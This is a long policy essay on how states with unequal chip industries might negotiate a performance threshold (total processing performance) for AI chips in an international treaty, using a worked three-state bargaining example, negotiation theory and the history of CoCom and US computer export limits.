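# Negotiating a common chip threshold among states with unequal chip industries

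## What a chip threshold is and who makes the chips it would cover

A chip threshold is a performance number that determines which processors a rule covers. Governments already use such numbers in export controls, the national rules that require a licence to send listed goods abroad. Some researchers and campaigners want to use one in a treaty that would limit or monitor the computing behind artificial intelligence (AI). No such treaty exists. States negotiating one would have to agree on the number even though they own, make and buy very different chips. A number that covered few of the chips in one country could cover most of those in another.

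A chip threshold would cover accelerators, which are processors built for the parallel arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. The best-known American example is Nvidia's H100, and the best-known Chinese one is Huawei's Ascend series. Treaty proposals tend to focus on accelerators because they can be counted. AI also needs data and algorithms, but Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are the easiest of the three to place under verifiable controls because they are physical objects. Accelerators also outperform ordinary processors by so much that a serious developer cannot do without them.

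A treaty could hardly cover every advanced chip, because the factories that make AI chips also make chips for phones and laptops. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the four largest American designers of AI accelerators used only about 12% of the world's most advanced logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) in 2025. Without a performance threshold, inspectors would have to account for every recent smartphone.

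The duties attached to a covered chip, meaning one above the threshold, could be light or heavy. The lightest would only require a state to declare how many covered chips it holds and where. An agreement might go further and confine them to listed data centres, or let foreign inspectors in to count them. Limits on use, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size, are the most demanding, because other states then need some way of knowing what the chips compute. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody can verify such limits today, but they think a few years of serious work could change this, with purpose-built monitoring hardware inside data centres and a separate facility that both sides have checked. How hard a government fights over the threshold will presumably depend on which duties come with it. A low threshold is tolerable if it only means some paperwork, but much less so if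 it means giving foreign inspectors access to a military data centre.

### Measuring a chip

The usual yardstick is total processing performance (TPP), which took its present form in US export law with the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The full definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls:

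TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed listed on the datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied.

Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that speed assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros in the data. Without sparsity, the speed is half as high, about 990 trillion. Total processing performance (TPP) is this lower speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, so the H100's TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. TPP is the same at 8 bits, because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. This figure also defines the H100-equivalent, the unit analysts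 use to add up different chips.

If a chip's TPP differs between number formats, the highest figure counts. This matters more as designers put effort into 4-bit arithmetic. In the keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu (2025), promised 4,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for the future Ascend 960, or 16,000 TPP. A year later, *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reported that one version, the 960PR, would double the expected 4-bit speed. If the baseline is the 2025 figure, that version's TPP rises to 32,000, even if it is no faster at 8 or 16 bits.

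TPP is also calculated from the highest speed the manufacturer advertises, and it ignores memory. Huawei makes its current Ascend 950 in two versions with the same compute die and therefore the same TPP of 8,000, but Epoch AI lists memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second for one and 4 for the other. A chip has to reread a model's weights repeatedly when the model generates text, so the second version is much better for that work. A negotiator who cared about text generation would want another measure alongside TPP.

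Datasheets are a weak basis for an agreement between rivals, and US rules contain a cruder fallback. They treat an advanced data-centre chip from an unvetted designer as above the threshold unless this presumption is rebutted. One way for the factory to rebut it is to attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, which it can estimate from the manufacturing process and the chip's area. Nvidia's newest accelerator, Rubin, has 336 billion (Mujtaba 2026, *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell*). The United States narrowed that route for some designers in November 2026, but a similar rule might suit a treaty whose parties distrust each other's datasheets.

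Chipmakers could also avoid a threshold based on TPP alone by splitting a chip into smaller ones. A threshold on performance density partly prevents this. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and the US definition counts only logic dies with modern, non-planar transistors. Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm² each, so its density is about 8,000 ÷ 800 = 10. If Huawei sold each die as a separate chip, each would have 4,000 TPP, below the main US threshold of 4,800. But the density would still be 10, and US rules also cover data-centre chips with at least 1,600 TPP and a density of at least 5.92. Chips a sixth the size of the original would fall below both TPP thresholds, at about 1,330 each, but the buyer would have to connect six times as many.

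By TPP, the accelerators now in use or entering use span a range of nearly sixty to one.

| Chip | Maker | Approximate TPP | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | 2,370 | 0.15 | Commonly quoted speed |
| A100 | Nvidia | 4,990 | 0.3 | Commonly quoted speed |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 5,000–6,000, by version | 0.3–0.4 | Commonly quoted speeds |
| Ascend 950PR and 950DT | Huawei | 8,000 | 0.5 | Xu |
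| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 12,500 | 0.8 | Xu, assuming 16-bit operations |
| H100 | Nvidia | 15,840 | 1 | Nvidia datasheet |
| B200 | Nvidia | 36,000 | 2.3 | Commonly quoted speed |
| B300 | Nvidia | 54,000 | 3.4 | Epoch AI, from 4-bit speed |
| Rubin | Nvidia | 140,000 | 8.8 | Commonly quoted speed |

The 910C figure is partly inferred, because Xu gave up to 300,000 trillion operations per second for a system of 384 chips without stating the precision. If he meant 16-bit operations, that is about 781 trillion per chip, or 12,500 TPP. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total output for 2026 works only if a 910C counts for roughly that much. On this measure, Huawei's main chip of 2025 scores higher than its successor because the newer chip has less silicon, probably because smaller dies are easier for a Chinese factory to make without defects. A threshold of 10,000 TPP would therefore cover the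 older chip but not the newer one.

### Counting one chip or the whole cluster

A per-chip threshold, such as 4,800 TPP, applies to each chip separately, however many the owner has. An aggregate threshold limits the total performance of all the chips in a cluster, a site or a country. The difference matters a good deal for Huawei, which makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. According to Xu, its Atlas 950 system links 8,192 Ascend 950DTs at full size. Together they provide about 65 million TPP, equivalent to more than 4,000 H100s, but a per-chip threshold of 10,000 TPP would not cover any of them.

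In November 2026, the United States adopted an aggregate threshold of 12 million TPP, about 758 H100-equivalents. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will supply more than that amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold applies to the combined computing of "linked data centers" as well as to single ones, since an operator could otherwise stay below it by dividing its chips among several buildings. Harack and colleagues plan for the same problem in a treaty, and assume, pessimistically, that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency.

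An aggregate threshold still needs a per-chip threshold to determine which chips count toward the total. Otherwise, phone chips would count too. The US licence requirement, for instance, applies only to chips that already meet the per-chip test.

### The same number in an export control and in a treaty

An export-control threshold decides what others may buy. A treaty threshold would decide what every party must submit to control, its own stock included.

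An export control set at 4,800 TPP stops Nvidia from shipping a B300 to a Chinese buyer without a licence, but it has no effect on a data centre in Virginia. A treaty with the same threshold would oblige the United States to declare every B300 in that data centre, and China to declare both its Ascends and its imported Nvidia chips. A leading state gives up some sales when it lowers its export threshold, whereas lowering a treaty threshold exposes more of its own machines to foreign scrutiny. American firms own most of the machines at present. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

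Nearly all the available evidence on how states set chip thresholds comes from export controls. These are good evidence on some points, such as whether a technical definition still works once engineers try to design around it, or how quickly a threshold becomes outdated. The H100 began shipping in 2022. By January 2026 it brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Later that year Nvidia started delivering systems built on Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. A treaty threshold would become outdated just as quickly. Export controls are much weaker evidence on what limits a state would accept on its own chips, because an exporter does not have to follow the threshold it sets for foreign buyers.

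### Who makes what

American firms design the most powerful accelerators, but they buy high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging largely from abroad. High-bandwidth memory is stacked memory that sits beside the logic die and feeds it data, and packaging joins the memory to the die. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025.

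TSMC, in Taiwan, has about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication and essentially controls the packaging process that leading accelerators use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, the memory comes from three firms: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Memory has also become the largest component cost, which Epoch AI puts at 63% of component spending on AI chips by late 2025, compared with 13–14% for the logic dies that TPP measures.

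Chip factories depend on the companies that make chipmaking equipment. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells extreme-ultraviolet lithography scanners, the machines that print the finest features on today's leading chips. Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron supply equipment for other steps, including coating and etching wafers. No Dutch accelerator appears in the table above, and none is likely to soon, but nobody could make a B300 without Dutch machines. South Korea is in a similar position because it supplies memory but its own accelerator designers are small. States like these would have relatively little to declare under a treaty but could do a lot to enforce it by refusing to supply a party that broke it.

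China has a smaller but complete accelerator industry and also imports heavily. Buyers there took about 4 million accelerators in 2025, according to figures from the market-research firm IDC in the Chinese financial news report *华为“韬定律”新进展* (Wallstreetcn, 2026). Nvidia supplied 55% of them and Chinese makers 41%. Huawei supplied 812,000, Alibaba's chip arm T-Head 265,000, and Kunlunxin and Cambricon about 116,000 each. The domestic share also includes foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the two Korean firms. The Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading foundry, and on Chinese memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to be less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in H100-equivalents.

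Most other states only buy accelerators or rent time on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule behind the 12-million line, also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that chips sent there too often end up elsewhere. Renting makes it hard to say whose computing a threshold covers. A data centre in Malaysia might hold chips that an American firm designed, that TSMC made with Korean memory, and that a Chinese company rents by the hour. The US limit on rented computing depends on where the customer is headquartered. A treaty would more likely depend on where the chips are, since inspectors need the host government's permission. Malaysia would then have to declare chips that its own firms neither designed nor use, and open them to inspection.

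## What leading, lagging and importing states would each want from the number

A state negotiating a chip threshold has to weigh the share of its own computing that the threshold would cover against the share of everybody else's. Its reason to sign is to have other states' chips covered, and in return it accepts burdens on its own, from paperwork to foreign inspectors. These two shares are enough for a rough guess at what each kind of state would want. The guesses below are inferences about hypothetical states, not positions that governments have announced.

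### A worked example

Suppose three states own the chips in the table. The quantities are made up, but the four performance figures, from lowest to highest, are close to those of an A100, an Ascend 910C, an H100 and a B200.

| State | Chips | Total TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1 million of 36,000 TPP; 1 million of 15,840 | 51.8 billion | 3.3 million |
| Laggard | 800,000 of 12,000 TPP; 600,000 of 5,000 | 12.6 billion | 795,000 |
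| Importer | 50,000 of 15,840 TPP; 50,000 of 5,000 | 1.0 billion | 66,000 |

The next table shows the share of computing that four possible thresholds would cover. The figure before the slash is for the state's own computing, and the figure after it is for the other two states' computing combined.

| Threshold (TPP) | Leader: own / others' | Laggard: own / others' | Importer: own / others' |
|---|---|---|---|
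| 4,800 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% / 76% | 76% / over 99% | 76% / 95% |
| 15,000 | 100% / 6% | 0% / over 99% | 76% / 80% |
| 20,000 | 69% / 0% | 0% / 68% | 0% / 56% |

The lagging state would want a threshold of 15,000 TPP. Its best chip has 12,000 TPP and the leading state's weaker chip has 15,840, so any threshold between the two would cover all of the leading state's chips and none of the lagging state's. Raising the threshold to 20,000 would exempt a million of the leading state's chips without benefiting the lagging state.

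The leader would want a threshold of 4,800. All of its chips are covered at both 4,800 and 15,000, so with the higher threshold it would lose sight of the laggard's computing without exempting any of its own. At 20,000 it could keep 31% of its computing out of the agreement, but it would learn nothing about any other state's computing.

The importer would prefer 20,000, because that threshold leaves out the H100-class chips it has bought and still covers more than half of what the other two states own. A threshold of 15,000 would be a poor choice for the importer, because it would have to declare its imported chips while the laggard declared none.

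A simple score makes the comparison explicit:

score = share of others' computing covered − w × share of own computing covered

The weight w is how much a state minds having its own chips covered, relative to how much it values coverage of the others'. Without an agreement the score is zero. If w is 0.6 for all three states, the scores are:

| Threshold (TPP) | Leader | Laggard | Importer |
|---|---|---|---|
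| 4,800 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 15,000 | −0.54 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 20,000 | −0.42 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The lagging state's preferred threshold is the worst one for the leading state. The leading state would do better with no treaty than with a threshold of 15,000 or 20,000, so only 4,800 and 10,000 would leave all three states better off.

Some of these preferences depend on the weight, w. The laggard prefers 15,000 at almost any value of w. The importer prefers 20,000 only if w is above about 0.52. Between about 0.19 and 0.52 it prefers 10,000, which covers more of the others' chips, and below 0.19 it prefers 4,800, which covers all of them. The leader prefers 4,800 as long as it wants a treaty, which here means as long as w is below 1. Heavier duties would presumably raise w for every state. At 0.8 the leader would reject 10,000 too, leaving only 4,800.

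The score gives equal weight to watching every other state, but an importer allied with the leader might care only about the laggard's chips. Its best number would then be 4,800, the same as the leader's.

Most changes to the number make no difference. Nobody in the example owns a chip between 12,000 and 15,840 TPP, so thresholds of 13,000 and 15,000 have identical effects. Because the example has only four chips, negotiators would in effect be choosing among five outcomes, including the one where the number is above 36,000 and covers nothing.

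### Complications

The leader's firms also sell graphics cards to gamers, and a threshold of 4,800 TPP would cover the fastest of these cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has about 5,300 TPP by commonly quoted speeds. If people in the leading state owned 5 million such cards, the leader would have to declare 7 million chips instead of 2 million, and most of the 7 million would be in private homes.

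Writers on verification mostly leave out consumer cards. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to track chips and enforce limits on them, covers only AI accelerators and leaves open whether anyone could use consumer cards to break an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes building treaty enforcement into the chips themselves, says that training across large numbers of home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible.

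The leader would therefore probably ask for a low number with an exemption for gaming cards. The laggard could reasonably object that gaming cards can also be installed in data centres, and that the exemption mainly helps the leader's firms. A threshold of 6,000 would leave out the RTX 4090 without an exemption, but it would also leave out the laggard's 600,000 weaker chips, which provide 24% of its computing.

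The example also treats each state's stock of chips as fixed. A laggard that had won a threshold of 15,000 TPP would have good reason to build more chips below it. It would need 300,000 of its 12,000-TPP chips to match a cluster of 100,000 of the leader's best, and 4.3 million to match everything the leader owns. That would take far more electricity and networking, but Huawei already sells large systems that combine many weaker chips. The laggard could also design a 14,900-TPP chip, which would be 24% faster and still exempt.

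Better inspection would not solve this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards, because rivals might build secret data centres or spread a training run over many sites. It counts fewer than 20 factories that inspectors would have to monitor. But under a threshold of 15,000, inspectors would have no right to track a chip of 12,000, however many the factory made. The leader's case for a low number is therefore stronger than it appears from the table, and it gets stronger the longer the treaty lasts.

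A leader that exports chips may want two numbers. Its chipmakers would like an export threshold above whatever they hope to sell, perhaps 20,000 if the importer is buying H100-class chips, while its security officials would want a treaty threshold of 4,800. A government could hold both positions, but the two numbers would affect each other. If the treaty allowed covered chips only in inspected data centres, the importer would have to accept inspectors before it could buy them, and the chipmakers would start lobbying for a higher treaty threshold as well. Negotiators might also borrow the export number simply because it exists. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* uses the US export definition as a starting point and as evidence that governments can define AI chips, but it does not propose copying the thresholds.

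The laggard's preference could change if it expects to catch up. If, three years from now, it replaced its 800,000 better chips with the same number at 20,000 TPP, a threshold of 15,000 would cover 84% of its computing instead of none. A laggard confident in its engineers would want a higher threshold from the start, or one that moves with the leader's best chip. A threshold set at 40% of the best chip's TPP would start at 14,400 and reach 28,800 once the leader had a chip of 72,000, so the laggard's new chips would still be exempt. By the same reasoning, the leader might accept a fixed threshold of 15,000 as a temporary concession if it thought the laggard would soon want chips faster than that.

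Both sides would therefore fight over how the number changes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed treaty proposals and found that most set a threshold on training computation, not on chips. Under those proposals, the threshold would be revised regularly, because better algorithms reduce the computation that a given model needs. Applied to chips, the same reasoning would support states that want to lower the threshold over time. States that want to raise it could point to faster hardware, since a fixed number covers more of the world's chips every year.

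An importer may care less about the number than about whether signing gets it chips. Another 50,000 H100-class chips would increase the example importer's computing by 76%, which may well matter more to it than keeping inspectors away from its existing chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and asks why chip producers would export advanced chips to a country that set itself up as a haven for unregulated computing. By that reasoning, an importer that stayed outside the agreement might have no chips to declare because nobody would sell to it.

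The same proposal needs only a small group of states to participate actively, so importers would have little influence over the threshold. It acknowledges that critics could see the agreement, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as unfairly dividing states that are allowed a dangerous capability from states that are not. An importer that shares this view could object to any threshold, even one that exempts all its chips.

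### Limiting total computing instead

An aggregate threshold removes the advantage of owning many weak chips. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Seven of the leader's best chips would fall just below that limit by capacity, as would 21 of the laggard's better chips or 50 of its weaker ones. This is even-handed, but it also gives the leader what it wants, because a limit that low would cover practically every AI data centre in all three states, as a per-chip threshold of 4,800 does.

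If the treaty also capped each country's total computing, the states would have to agree on quotas. An equal cap of 800,000 H100-equivalents would require the leader to switch off about three quarters of its computing and the laggard to switch off none, while the importer could grow twelvefold. If every state halved its computing instead, the leader would keep its four-to-one advantage over the laggard. A freeze at present levels would also preserve that advantage and would hold the importer to 2% of the leader's computing. Presumably the laggard would argue for equal caps, the leader for proportional ones, and the importer for room to grow.

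National quotas may be harder to negotiate than a per-chip threshold because they make the ranking of states explicit. A per-chip number looks technical, so a government can accept one without admitting to its public that it has agreed to stay behind.

### Bargaining over the number

With the weight at 0.6, all three states gain from a threshold of either 4,800 or 10,000, but the leader prefers 4,800 and the other two prefer 10,000. Political scientists would call this a coordination problem with a conflict over who gains. Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that negotiations over radio, satellites and telecommunications were mostly of this kind. The states disagreed about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of deals in which no state can gain unless another loses.

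In Krasner's account, power decided those disputes. States created common rules for dividing up the radio spectrum, where none of them could settle the matter alone, but not for radio broadcasting or remote sensing by satellite, where power was unequal and they disagreed on basic principles. Chips fall between these cases, because the leader can restrict the laggard's imports without anyone's agreement but can't control the laggard's domestic chip production in the same way. If Krasner is right, the leader should become more interested in a treaty as that production grows.

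Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, added a less obvious point: states may bargain harder when they expect a deal to last. In Fearon's model two states must choose between two deals. Both would rather have either deal than none, but they disagree on which is better, and each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. Once they have agreed, each is tempted to cheat while the other complies. If neither gives in immediately, the average wait for an agreement is:

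T = (x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x and y are the values of the two deals to the state that prefers x, on a scale from 0 to 1. The terms c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without a deal, and r is the annual discount rate, which is low if a state cares almost as much about next year as about this one.

In one of Fearon's examples, x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and the discount rate is 10%, which gives an average wait of one year. Halving the discount rate doubles the wait to two years, because winning the better deal is worth more to a state that cares about the distant future. With the discount rate still at 10% but costs of 1 each, the wait is five years. States that are patient and fairly comfortable without an agreement may therefore hold out for a very long time. These waits are for the slowest of the model's equilibria, and states could also settle sooner.

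When neither state knows how much the delay is hurting the other, the state harmed less by having no deal holds out longer and gets the deal it prefers. For chips, it is unclear which state that would be. The laggard may be suffering under export controls that a treaty could relax. The leader may fear what the laggard is building, or may be content with its lead.

Fearon's Cold War cases resemble chip negotiations more closely than his algebra does. In 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued against giving up American bargaining power for little in return, on the grounds that the Soviet economy could not keep up with US military output indefinitely. A government that expects its chip lead to widen could reason the same way, and so could a laggard that expects to catch up. If both are optimistic, both will wait. By the end of the SALT I talks in 1972, satellites had made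 it possible to check compliance, and the main difficulty was agreeing which missiles would count and how many each side could have. A chip treaty would face the same two questions, because the per-chip threshold would determine which chips count and any quotas would determine how many each state could have.

The model allows only two deals, whereas real negotiators can usually settle somewhere in between, and Fearon accepts that theory gives no clear prediction once they can make any offer. A chip threshold is harder to compromise on in this way than a sum of money, because only a few of the possible numbers would differ in effect. Assuming two deals may therefore be a fair approximation for the number itself. It is a poor approximation for the whole treaty, because states can accept a less favourable threshold in exchange for lighter duties or a supply of chips.

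The other limit is a selection effect. States that think nobody could enforce an agreement have no reason to bargain seriously over its terms, so the negotiations on record tend to be the ones where enforcement looked possible. This makes bargaining look like the main obstacle even where it is not. The absence of a chip treaty is therefore weak evidence of a conflict over the threshold, since governments may doubt that they could verify a treaty, or few of them may want one.

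Levy, Young and Zürn object to Krasner's picture for a different reason in *The Study of International Regimes* (1995). States setting up new rules seldom know all the possible deals or what each would be worth, so they look for better deals as well as fight over shares. Young had already developed this idea, which he called institutional bargaining, in *The politics of international regime formation* (1989).

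Young also thought that uncertainty could help. *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991) describes a "veil of uncertainty", where the parties cannot easily predict how an arrangement will affect their interests over time. They know who they are and what they own, unlike the people behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance, who do not know their place in society. A government that cannot tell whom a rule will favour has less reason to fight for a version that suits it.

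Some economic models support this. Kolstad's *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements* measures the difficulty of an agreement by the side payments needed to make it worthwhile for everyone, and finds that uncertainty about costs and benefits makes agreement easier. But Koremenos's *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) argues that governments may refuse to commit themselves if they expect circumstances to change what they get from a deal, and that a limited duration can insure them against this. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) describes a related problem in which a party that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. A leader might therefore doubt a laggard's promise to accept the threshold permanently, and expect new demands once the laggard's industry has grown.

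Governments can predict which chips a threshold would cover over the next two or three years better than they can after that. Huawei has announced its accelerators years in advance, so a government can look up which of them a proposed number would cover, but it has little idea what its own firms or anyone else's will be making in ten years. This suggests that states might agree more easily on a procedure for updating the threshold than on today's number, because they can't easily tell whom the procedure will favor. A short treaty might also help, because it limits the damage from a bad guess and, by Fearon's reasoning, makes holding out less worthwhile. But few governments would build an expensive inspection system for a treaty that might lapse in three years.

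### Predictions

Five predictions follow. They are inferences from the example and the theory, and the history of export controls can count for or against them.

1. Governments will favour numbers that spare their own main products. In a treaty, this means a threshold just above the chips they own. In an export control, it means one just above the chips or machines their firms most want to sell. A government that volunteered for a number that hurt its own industry more than its competitors', and got nothing in return, would count against this.

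2. Much of the argument will be about which products count, through definitions and exemptions. If negotiators settle the definitions quickly and then argue for years about the number alone, the prediction is wrong.

3. Where industries are very unequal, states will reach a common number through pressure or compensation, and the result will be closest to what the state with least to lose from failure wanted. The prediction fails if such states often converge on technical grounds alone, or if the state that most needs a deal gets its way.

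4. States without an accelerator industry will bargain mainly over access to chips. They will accept a number they dislike if it comes with reliable supply, and will resist a harmless one if it does not. Importers that campaigned hard over the threshold itself would be evidence against this.

5. A fixed number will not last. Producers will press to raise it as their ordinary products approach it, and a group that needs unanimity will revise it too slowly. A threshold that survived several generations of chips without a dispute would refute this.

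## Computer performance limits agreed under CoCom and Wassenaar

Allied governments with very unequal computer industries have agreed on performance limits for computer exports several times since the 1980s. These agreements are evidence of how such states settle on a limit and how long it lasts.

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) was the forum for these limits during the Cold War. The United States and its allies set it up in Paris in 1949 to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc, as Wallerstein and Snyder recount in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (1991). The Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank, counted 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

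CoCom controlled a product only if every member agreed, but the United States made most of the proposals. In 1990 a delegation from the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, visited CoCom's headquarters and heard an estimate that the United States might account for 99% of all additions to the control lists. The National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports* (1991) also records that British officials wanted to keep the unanimity rule because they thought only consensus could keep competition between exporters fair. The United States had also put pressure on other countries outside the voting process. In the early 1950s Congress threatened to cut off economic aid to any country that would not cooperate.

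Until the mid-1980s the United States controlled exports of nearly all computers to communist countries, so an exact performance limit mattered little. But manufacturers around the world were soon selling millions of personal computers, and no government could keep track of them all, so the US Commerce Department lifted controls on machines such as the IBM PC-XT in January 1985. From then on, officials needed a way to separate mass-market computers from the ones still worth controlling.

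### The US–Japan supercomputer arrangement

The United States and Japan, which made the most powerful supercomputers, settled the limit for these machines between themselves. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, traces the arrangement to 1984, when Japanese companies had begun to compete seriously with American ones. For seven years the two governments coordinated exports of about ten machines, which they listed by name. They added new models that exceeded 100 million floating-point operations per second (Mflops).

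The American interest is fairly clear, since a limit on American companies alone would have sent their customers to Japan without keeping supercomputers from anyone. Even so, American manufacturers complained that their government's decisions seemed arbitrary and that Japanese producers did not face the same standards. The Japanese government's aims are harder to establish, but Japan was exempt from the safeguards against misuse that buyers of American supercomputers normally had to accept, such as round-the-clock surveillance or audits of what the machine had been running. According to the National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991), these safeguards applied everywhere except the United States, Canada and Japan.

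Western European governments were therefore allies in CoCom but ordinary customers under the supercomputer arrangement. The officials and industrialists who met the 1990 delegation strongly disliked American rules on re-exporting American goods, and many saw the rules as a threat to national sovereignty. French industrialists said the rules had helped American firms keep their technological lead and had driven foreign firms to design American parts out of their products. These complaints were about American controls in general, and the supercomputer limit does not seem to have been a particular grievance. When Europeans argued about which goods to free from controls, they tended to pick ones they hoped to sell. German officials, for example, were pleased with an American proposal on machine tools and wanted a more generous one on telecommunications equipment for Eastern Europe.

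European governments gained influence over supercomputer export controls once their own firms looked likely to make supercomputers. By late 1990 several of these firms seemed ready to enter the market, and the US–Japan arrangement did not bind them. The White House announced a revised arrangement in June 1991. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991) said that the two governments would seek the cooperation of European countries with emerging suppliers. The revision also eased the safeguards for close allies such as Britain and France, but South Korea and Sweden still had to submit a safeguards plan.

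South Korean officials told the 1990 delegation that they would rather join CoCom than sign a bilateral agreement with Washington, partly because members could argue for lifting controls on goods they wanted to sell.

The 1991 revision defined a supercomputer as any machine above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It also gave the United States and Japan 30 days to review each other's licence applications, which presumably eased suspicions that one side was more lenient. Two years later the Clinton administration proposed raising the limit to 2,000 MTOPS, but the two governments settled on 1,500.

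Goodman and colleagues do not explain the shortfall. One possibility is that an increase at the lower end mainly helped American firms, whose workstations were starting to cross the old limit, and did less for Japanese firms, which sold larger machines. Some American officials may also have preferred a lower number. Either way, the two governments could settle on a number between their positions because computers by then came in almost every size. Negotiators setting a threshold for AI chips would have fewer meaningful numbers to choose from.

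### How the limits rose in the 1990s

MTOPS was the unit of a measure called composite theoretical performance, which CoCom adopted in June 1990. It was meant to rate everything from small computers to supercomputers on one scale. The formula took account of word length, another name for bit length, by multiplying the processor's speed by:

1/3 + (word length ÷ 96)

A 64-bit operation therefore counted in full, and a 16-bit operation counted as half.

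CoCom also raised its limits for ordinary computers in June 1990. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) notes that CoCom did not raise the supercomputer limits, which had barely changed for years. The computer subpanel expected desktop machines to pass 100 Mflops during 1991, which would increase the number of sites officials had to police from a few hundred to tens of thousands.

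The subpanel wanted a limit that adjusted automatically, such as one that always covered a fixed percentage of the most powerful machines. It also proposed "sunset" clauses that would end controls on a product after a set period unless a government agency objected. A computer costing $1 million or more might stay under control for ten years, and one costing $4,000 or less for two. British officials thought such clauses dangerous and preferred to review products case by case. Governments kept using fixed numerical limits and raised them from time to time.

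Much of the pressure to lift the limits came from American manufacturers. In February 1993 an employee at Silicon Graphics, a workstation company, challenged President Clinton to lift them because the company's workstations now exceeded the limits. Goodman and colleagues observed that the government tended to put off reviews until industry pressure built up, and they recommended a review at least once a year.

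Their study proposed a method for choosing the number. The lower bound was the performance that foreign buyers could already get, either from their own industries or by buying computers too small and common to track. The researchers put this at 4,000–5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to exceed 16,000 before 2000. The upper bound came from military uses. One group of research and design tasks started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of operational tasks, such as detailed weather forecasting, at about 10,000. A limit made sense only between the two bounds. If ordinary computers became powerful enough for the military tasks, no useful limit would remain, and the researchers suspected this would happen for most of those tasks within a few years.

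In January 1996 the United States set different licensing limits for computer exports to different destinations. Exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence. Exports to many countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe needed one only above 10,000 MTOPS. For China, Russia and others in their group, the limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones.

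*Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), criticised the Stanford study for offering no empirical evidence that computers below its lower bound were uncontrollable. According to GAO, the study also did not assess what China or Russia could do with the newly freed machines, and the government did no threat analysis before it raised the limits. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had already gathered information on how such computers could help countries of concern design nuclear weapons, but the Commerce Department said the decision did not draw on it. An Energy Department study finished in June 1998 concluded that the computers could help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a ban on nuclear testing. Officials also could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 for military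 buyers when the Stanford study had called anything below 4,000 uncontrollable.

GAO also disputed that such computers were available elsewhere. It found only three Japanese companies competing worldwide, plus one German and one British company that sold mainly in Europe. China's own machines reached an estimated 2,500 MTOPS and India's about 2,000. The Commerce Department replied that looking only at foreign suppliers was an outdated Cold War habit.

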